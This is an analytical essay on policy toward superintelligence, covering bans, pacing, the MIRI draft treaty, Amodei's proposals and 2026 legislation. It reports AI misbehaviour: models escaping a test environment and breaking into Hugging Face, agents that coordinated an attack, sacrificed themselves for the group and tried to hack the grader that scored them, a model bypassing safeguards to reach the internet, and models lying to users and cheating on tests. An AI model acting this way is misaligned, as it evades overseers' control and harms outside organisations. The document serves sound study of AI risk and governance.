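# Policy responses to the expected transition beyond human intelligence: delay, governance and acceptance

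## The expected transition and the kinds of response to it

The transition beyond human intelligence is the expected period in which the most capable minds cease to be human, whether it takes months or decades. It runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, to superintelligence, an artificial system much more capable than humans at practically all of them. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly aim to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. People who expect such companies to succeed disagree about whether to delay the transition, govern it while development continues, or accept it.

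There is no agreed boundary between AGI and superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty prohibiting it, sets a lower threshold of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system could outperform every individual at every task and still achieve less than a large laboratory or ministry, so the choice of definition determines how early a ban would apply.

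### Machines that design better machines

The classic argument for expecting a rapid transition comes from the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) quotes the core of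 this argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

The process is now called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. This is broader than Good's version because the systems only have to help, so the loop can begin while people still do much of the work.

Good's definition yields one improved machine. Runaway improvement also requires that large improvements remain for the machines to find, and that finding one does not make the next much harder to find. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the early literature, reports doubts about whether this would happen. McDermott objected that there are no good examples of algorithms that could go on improving indefinitely. Hall argued that a lone machine would do better to specialise and trade than to spend its resources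 on improving itself, though he added that a community of trading machines might improve rapidly together and leave humans behind.

How fast such a loop would run depends on how much of the work still needs people. If people do a share *h* of the work and machines do the rest in negligible time, development goes at most 1/*h* times as fast as it did when people did everything. That limit is twice as fast when *h* is one half and a hundred times as fast when *h* is one hundredth. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who draw on it, warn that the modest gains from automating the first half of the work could create a false impression of safety.

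They also distinguish two speeds of takeoff. In a soft takeoff, machines become far more powerful than humans slowly enough for people to keep interacting with them and correcting them. In a hard takeoff, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. A hard takeoff could come from better software, from machines designing ever faster hardware, or from an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump in capability. Many responses depend on which kind occurs. Gradually integrating AIs into the economy, for instance, requires a soft takeoff. A slow start would not remove the risk of a hard takeoff, because a takeoff might stay soft for ten years and then turn hard.

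### Why prediction is supposed to fail

Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, was chiefly interested in what people could know about the world after the explosion. He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would create a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Forecasters normally extrapolate from past inventions and behaviour, but once the inventors are cleverer than any person, forecasters would have to anticipate ideas that no person could have had. Vinge called this event the Singularity, the point at which "our models must be discarded".

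The expected transition involves more than faster thinking. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and doubted that a thousand years of such a life would produce any human insight. He used "strong superhumanity" only for minds that differ from ours in kind as well as speed, and thought the best guesses about the world after the transition had to start from such minds. Earlier, Good had hoped that his theory of the brain would partly explain the first ultraintelligent machine, but he declined to guess at the principles of the machines it would design.

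The unpredictability of systems more intelligent than humans can be overstated. Omohundro and Bostrom, whose arguments Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, hold that some behaviour is predictable from the structure of goals alone. Extra resources and continued existence are useful for almost any aim, so a wide range of capable systems would tend to seek both. If that is right, people can foresee some of the dangers without foreseeing the inventions. If prediction failed completely, neither optimists nor pessimists would have grounds for confidence.

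The argument for expecting the transition has held up better than the predicted dates. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century, and Vinge said he would be surprised if the transition happened before 2005 or after 2030. It may also not be a single event. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. They suggest that progress might simply keep accelerating, in which case the arrival of human-level AI would not be the one great step that people imagine. A policy designed to take effect at an unmistakable moment of transition might then never be triggered.

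### Control, benefit and harm

Policy today mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training compute is the computation used to build a model. For a frontier model, this requires many thousands of advanced chips, which is why so many proposals try to count and monitor them.

Good's condition that the machine be docile has grown into the research field of alignment, which aims to make a system pursue what its makers intend. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, illustrates the difficulty with an order to "make all people happy". A machine could follow the order literally by killing everyone, since no unhappy person would remain, or by surgically fixing a smile on every face. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that a sufficiently intelligent system could also understand human values perfectly well and still disagree with them, as people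 often do with one another. This is probably a greater worry than the lack of common sense that the example suggests.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, after which nobody would need to work. Good thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

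### Two classifications

Sotala and Yampolskiy divide the responses into engineering proposals, which concern the design and confinement of the machines, and societal proposals. They sort the societal proposals into five groups and judge each.

Writers give several different reasons for *doing nothing*. Some think AGI is too remote to deserve attention. Others think it carries little risk, or that work on the problem will be more effective later. A few hold that human extinction would not matter if better minds took our place. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that ignoring the risk requires confidence in at least one of these claims, and that the record of expert prediction does not justify confidence that AGI is near or that it is far. They compare the risk to that of asteroid impacts. Even an estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact per hundred thousand years implies less than a 0.1%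 chance in the next century, yet people still consider it worth studying how to prevent impacts.

*Integrating AIs into society* means relying on law, property and shared values. The economist Hanson proposed that humans worry less about what AGIs want and more about whether they obey the law, so that people could live on their accumulated wealth much as pensioners do. Sotala and Yampolskiy respond with the example of British working horses. Their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, because the wage at which they could have kept their jobs did not cover their feed. They conclude that integration works only if someone can already build trustworthy AGIs to enforce the rules on the others.

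*Regulating research* includes review boards, public funding for safety work, international surveillance, and efforts to make safety research outpace capabilities research. The two authors support regulation in general, partly because they consider an arms race one of the worst possible scenarios, but they do not claim to know which form would work.

*Enhancing humans*, through brain implants or by copying minds into computers, is meant to let people keep up with the machines. Some researchers think it might buy time but doubt that it would be enough, since machines not limited by human design would probably overtake the enhanced humans eventually.

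*Relinquishing the technology* means outlawing AGI or restricting the hardware that it needs. They do not consider this viable, because nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology.

The other classification comes from Barnett and Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. They describe four trajectories that states might follow.

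In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries first build an off switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They may later use it to impose a global moratorium, possibly for decades, until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. *Light-Touch* leaves most decisions to the companies, and MIRI's *Summary* of the paper likens it to the situation in April 2026. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, development stays slow because each country fears that rivals will attack its projects, for instance by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by destroying data centres.

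Barnett and Scher rate each trajectory for four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and lock-in of bad values or regimes. The halt scores low on the first three and medium on lock-in. The national project scores high on everything except misuse. Light-Touch scores high on loss of control and misuse, and medium on the rest. Sabotage scores high on war, low on misuse, and medium on the rest. Barnett and Scher consider every trajectory except the halt unacceptably dangerous. These ratings are their own judgements and assume that loss of control is the default outcome if superintelligence is built soon. Readers who doubt that assumption have much less reason to prefer the halt, whose listed drawbacks include that it is hard to implement, slows AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

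Sotala was at MIRI when he and Yampolskiy dismissed relinquishment in their survey. A decade later, MIRI's governance team regards a halt as the most credible path to avoiding extinction. The two positions are fairly close, because the survey rejected giving up the technology permanently and the proposed halt is temporary. Circumstances have also changed. In 2015 several writers still thought a country could develop AGI with far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons require, but frontier training now needs many chips in large installations.

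### Delay, governance and acceptance

The nine entries reduce to three responses once one asks what happens if nobody proves anything, and who has to do the proving.

| Response | Entries on the two lists | Default | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Relinquishing the technology; Off Switch and Halt; Threat of Sabotage | Nobody builds superintelligence yet | Developers must show that it would be safe |
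| Governance | Regulating research; integrating AIs into society; US National Project | Development continues under rules | Developers must meet the rules; authorities must find a danger before they stop a project |
| Acceptance | Doing nothing; enhancing humans; Light-Touch | The transition comes | Opponents must show that stopping it is possible and worth the cost |

Some entries fit these categories only loosely. The national project is governance in that a state takes charge, but the state's aim is to go faster. Sabotage delays development, but a rival may resort to it out of fear, without weighing any evidence. Light-Touch is acceptance in effect, though many who favour it would say they are waiting for clearer signs of danger. Doing nothing because AGI seems remote is also acceptance only in effect, since those who favour it accept a forecast rather than the transition itself.

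Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the default then prevails. The 2025 public statement against superintelligence, which the treaty proposal quotes, would keep a prohibition in force until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control as well as strong public buy-in, so the ban would continue while doubt remained. Under Posner's scheme, one of the regulatory proposals in the survey, a federal board would review dangerous research and forbid a project only if it found an undue risk to human survival, so an undecided board would let the project proceed. Two people with the same estimate of the danger can therefore support opposite policies.

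One person can also hold all three positions in sequence. She might want monitoring of frontier models now, a pause if they reach some dangerous level of ability, and superintelligent machines once people know how to build them safely. MIRI's preferred trajectory is similar, since the off switch does not require prior agreement on a halt, and the halt is meant to end with a more mature field developing the technology cautiously. Vinge combined the positions differently. He thought competition made the Singularity impossible to prevent, but that people could set its initial conditions and so steer toward a less hostile outcome.

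The order of the steps can change the result. MIRI warns that a halt that follows a successful national project would carry a greater risk of authoritarian lock-in than one that countries build together, because a single party would already hold a decisive advantage. A permanent ban, which a few writers in the survey were prepared to consider, would rule out later acceptance. Nobody could reconsider a transition that ended in human extinction.

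## Prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and he expected robotics to produce machines more intelligent than people. He thought small groups would be able to misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large installations. He also thought the products might copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep spreading. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous of this work, even though that meant not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as one precedent.

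Unlike Joy, most people who want to prohibit superintelligence today want a ban that ends once developers meet stated conditions. They also think frontier AI is easier to monitor than the technologies Joy feared. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion that building it requires a large and traceable industrial process, much like building nuclear weapons. He adds that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, so he wants governments to act soon.

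### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the best-known recent case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, everyone will die. Their argument has four premises.

1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers as an engineer reads code.
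2. Developers therefore cannot specify a system's goals or check which goals it has acquired. Training rewards good behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.
3. A system far more capable than humans, with goals that do not include their survival, would defeat them. It might kill people to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of taking resources they need.
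4. There is no second attempt, because nobody would survive the failure to learn from it.

They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence in this way, everyone will die, and that governments must therefore stop everyone from building it. The argument does not depend on knowing when superintelligence will be built or how it would win. One can likewise predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting its moves.

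There is good evidence that developers do not understand their systems, but the evidence about those systems' goals is more mixed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, points out that users can still get frontier models to do things their makers tried to prevent, and that the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. This shows that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but not how far a superintelligence's goals would be from those of its makers. A model that cheats on programming tests may otherwise do roughly what its users want. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even goals close to the intended ones would be fatal, because very few goals, pursued by something so powerful, would let people survive. Anyone who thinks training already gets models' goals mostly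 right will doubt this.

The claim that there is no second attempt depends on how much people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Supporters of continued development can argue that these failures came early, did limited damage and gave the companies a chance to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from systems too weak to overpower humanity would have to work, untested, on the first system strong enough to do so.

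### The Statement on Superintelligence

People can support a ban without accepting all of this. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

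The Statement is short, which probably helped it attract such different people, but it leaves most of the policy undefined. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how many could dissent from a consensus. Public buy-in might mean an opinion poll, a referendum or a legislative vote, in one country or in all of them. Some signatories may consider buy-in morally necessary even if the technical problem were solved, while others may want it only as a check on the experts. The Statement also does not specify which work short of superintelligence governments should stop. Signatories could expect anything from a five-year ban to a permanent one.

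### The draft agreement

The MIRI researchers wrote their draft to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. They describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

Under Article I, countries would not develop superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to do so, and they would prevent work that materially advances toward it. They would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, other members' reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. This goes further than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose nuclear-armed members promise not to help other states obtain the weapons. The drafters wanted a stronger commitment because they think even one superintelligence anywhere would be unacceptable.

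Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Building a system to test for that ability would be unsafe, so the drafters add a presumption that unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Enforcers would therefore rely on the limits rather than the definition.

Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, that would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

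Article IV limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers disclose code and data beforehand, use only listed techniques, and need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles |
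| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The ceiling is below the amount of training compute developers had already used when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not make large improvements to them. The drafters would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

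Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that inspectors can visit. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a prohibited project. Owners would keep their chips, but officials would track new chips from the factory and monitor chip use through on-site inspectors, cameras and power measurements. If officials could not verify how a facility's chips were being used, its operators would have to switch them off.

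Limits on hardware would not be enough because the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without monitoring. Article VIII therefore restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. Under Article IX, each government would penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

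Article X relies on national intelligence agencies, inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. Under Article XI, a country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then impose extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" under Article XII, which could extend to disabling the country's chips. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement and could escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting those countries' projects.

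Enforcement against the two leading powers looks weak. The Council must agree unanimously before it orders an inspection or finds a violation, so the United States or China could block either step against itself. The drafters partly make up for this by having each country use its own intelligence services to verify compliance. In a serious dispute, though, each country would have to rely on its own intelligence and its willingness to act alone.

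The drafters accept that governments lack the political will for the full agreement today. They propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and to add restrictions as support grows. This gradual approach is hard to reconcile with their warning that delay makes a ban harder, because chips spread and algorithms improve. They also concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, expose secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It could fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with few chips.

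### Banning AGI but keeping tools

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would stop development before AGI, which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which avoids that combination. A tool might be brilliant at one kind of science, or competent at many tasks under close human supervision. Aguirre objects to the combination because it would let companies replace people entirely. He thinks many of the dangers, including war and the concentration of power, would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

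He proposes that governments measure and report the computation behind AI systems, and set hard caps on the computation used to train and run them. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would have some legal protection. The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone built them.

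In practice, Aguirre and the MIRI drafters would stop development at a similar point, since the draft aims to halt progress before AGI can automate AI research. They differ more on how to do it. Aguirre's caps cover running a model as well as training it, so they also limit how fast a system can work. His main measures do not ban research, so regulators would have to keep lowering the caps as algorithms improved.

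The boundary between a tool and an AGI may be hard to maintain, because a company can often make a general and very capable model more autonomous by adding software that lets it act without supervision. Developers have also moved closer to the boundary since Aguirre wrote. By December 2026, the Associated Press was describing frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems independently (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

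### What the delay is for

Aguirre allows that humanity may later choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. The MIRI drafters suggest some conditions for lifting their ban. Alignment researchers should have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and there should be an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project should build the system. Leaders might also want plans for mass unemployment and for preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

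The drafters think this could take decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Leaders could end a long pause early if the work went well.

Yudkowsky and Soares have less confidence in today's researchers. They suggest using the time to make humans more intelligent, for instance through biotechnology, so that enhanced people could do the later work on superintelligence. Such people would at least begin with human motives, which nobody knows how to give a machine. The usual objection to enhancement, that machines would overtake the enhanced humans anyway, is much weaker if a ban holds machines back. The time required is a bigger difficulty. If enhancement worked only on people not yet born, the ban would have to last a generation before they could begin work. Nobody has shown that enhancement would produce the researchers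 the plan needs, either.

### Does the case need near-certain doom?

The drafters of the agreement argue that the case for a ban holds even for someone who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict safeguards against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. Some people inside the companies are more worried, including Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI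 Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

There is a case for a ban even if extinction is far from certain. Suppose a ban would halve the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. If that risk is 90%, the ban lowers it by 45 percentage points, and if it is 10%, by five. With about eight billion people alive, a five-point reduction still means 400 million fewer expected deaths, several times the death toll of the Second World War.

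The case for a ban becomes more fragile as the risk from superintelligence falls. Suppose the ban also made a war over enforcement, a permanent tyranny or a careless secret project more likely, and so added six percentage points of equally grave risk. That would cancel a gain of five points but hardly affect a gain of 45. The comparison with nuclear safety is also incomplete, because a safer reactor still produces electricity, while a ban withholds whatever good superintelligence might do. Bostrom has replied to advocates of a ban that people also die if nobody builds it. If the risk is 10%, the decision depends on how much safer the delay would make the eventual attempt and how dangerous the ban itself would be.

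### Would a ban require oppressive surveillance?

The controls on chips would change little for most people, since few individuals own anything close to 16 H100s. Governments also already inspect private facilities to guard against smaller dangers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

Watching researchers would be more intrusive. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development. Governments could plausibly interview a group of that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments would have to watch more of these people if more of them became able to do dangerous research. The limits on publishing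 and teaching also raise free speech questions. The closest American precedent is the "born secret" rule, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and the courts have never settled whether it is constitutional.

The drafters reply that the current course carries a much greater risk of authoritarianism. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. But this danger arises only if the company succeeds in making the superintelligence obey, which the drafters think unlikely on the current course. There are also ways to limit the power of AI companies without a ban. A better reply is that a ban could leave ordinary computers alone if it were in force while dangerous AI still needed thousands of specialised chips. If algorithms improved until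 home computers were enough, enforcers would have to monitor those too, which the drafters agree would be morally undesirable. How oppressive the surveillance became would therefore depend largely on how early the ban began and how well it limited research.

### Campaigns and parliaments in late 2026

In September 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, defined as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent human authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that might contribute to such a system. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right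 approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

Supporters want Britain to lead an international effort. The Labour peer Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, points to Britain's central role in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified, and to its early standards for in vitro fertilisation. Burnham also wants an international agreement, but his proposals do not include a ban. He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four proposals: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents,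 independent assessment of the companies, and benefits for the public. A Commons committee has gone somewhat further and asked for a regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The House version would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Because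 "most fields" is a low threshold, the ban might well apply to AGI.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. A government could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department understaffed. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

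Unlike the Statement, the American bill would make the ban on superintelligence permanent, with no scientific or public test for lifting it. Supporters of superintelligence would have to persuade a later Congress to repeal it. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, which matters because the MIRI drafters estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

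Both versions of the bill went to committee, and the Republican-controlled Congress was unlikely to pass them. Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants them to take up a pause and a ban on their first day. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again demanded both measures. President Trump opposes restrictions that could slow the industry, and overriding a veto would require two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

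## Slowing frontier development without stopping it

Pacing is the policy of slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Unlike a ban, it would let developers build more capable systems, but slowly enough that people can study each generation of models before it helps to build the next. A pause is a form of pacing if work resumes on a fixed date, but a temporary prohibition if work resumes only when developers have demonstrated safety.

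### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later published the Statement on Superintelligence, released an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

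No leading developer announced a pause, and in July Musk launched a competitor, xAI. Governments held a safety summit that autumn and collected voluntary commitments from the companies, but no government imposed a moratorium.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants to slow down but thinks the proposal made little sense in 2023. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that researchers could have done little with the extra time, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for laboratory research, but it is weaker against the rest of the letter, since people could have written protocols and set up audits without better models to study.

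### Carlsmith on capability restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues more generally in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development depends on three abilities. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. If evaluators find a danger and researchers cannot fix it in time, restraint is the only option left. AI systems might do most of the safety research, but they would also need time to do it.

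Carlsmith thinks that opponents of restraint often avoid this point. Some of them admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down. If they still reject slowing down, their plan for those scenarios is, in effect, to die. He therefore puts special weight on having the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". Someone can support this without wanting to slow down yet. He also accepts that a delay would withhold the benefits of safe superintelligence from people alive now and might leave civilisation exposed to other dangers for longer.

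He considers restraint on algorithms harder than restraint on computing power because algorithmic research is difficult to monitor. Like the MIRI drafters, he expects better algorithms to make limits on chips less effective over time.

Another distinction is between "red-lighting", which halts all further progress, and "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. A halt is simpler to design, because an international body that approved new systems would have to evaluate them, and countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets with it. Governments could start with a halt and work out the approvals later, but they would not have long if some development continued despite the halt. Pacing lets development continue in steps, so any international version of it would have to solve the harder problem of approvals from the start.

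Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, or would unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. A badly judged slowdown could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, or leave an overhang that hits an unprepared society when the restrictions end. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though fairly pessimistic about both. He adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

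### The events of 2026

Amodei decided it was time to slow down partly because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way, but his timeline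 depends on a separate forecast of how fast their abilities will grow.

His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. METR later found some support for this when Anthropic let METR researchers review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the acceleration to AI, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to measure, so the estimate may not hold for choosing research directions or noticing that a result is wrong.

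Employees of AI companies had meanwhile published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's essay links to where he states his goal. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. Amodei published his essay the next day.

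He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators also matter for the later steps, because a company is unlikely to slow down for long unless it can check that its rivals have done the same.

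Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Later that month, an internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

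The companies continued to release products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. These releases are compatible with pacing as Amodei defines it, because he never proposed to stop training or technical progress. Outsiders therefore cannot judge from release dates whether a company has slowed down.

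### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. He thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds in a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

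Anthropic's CEO wants federal legislation to follow five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarise the principles.

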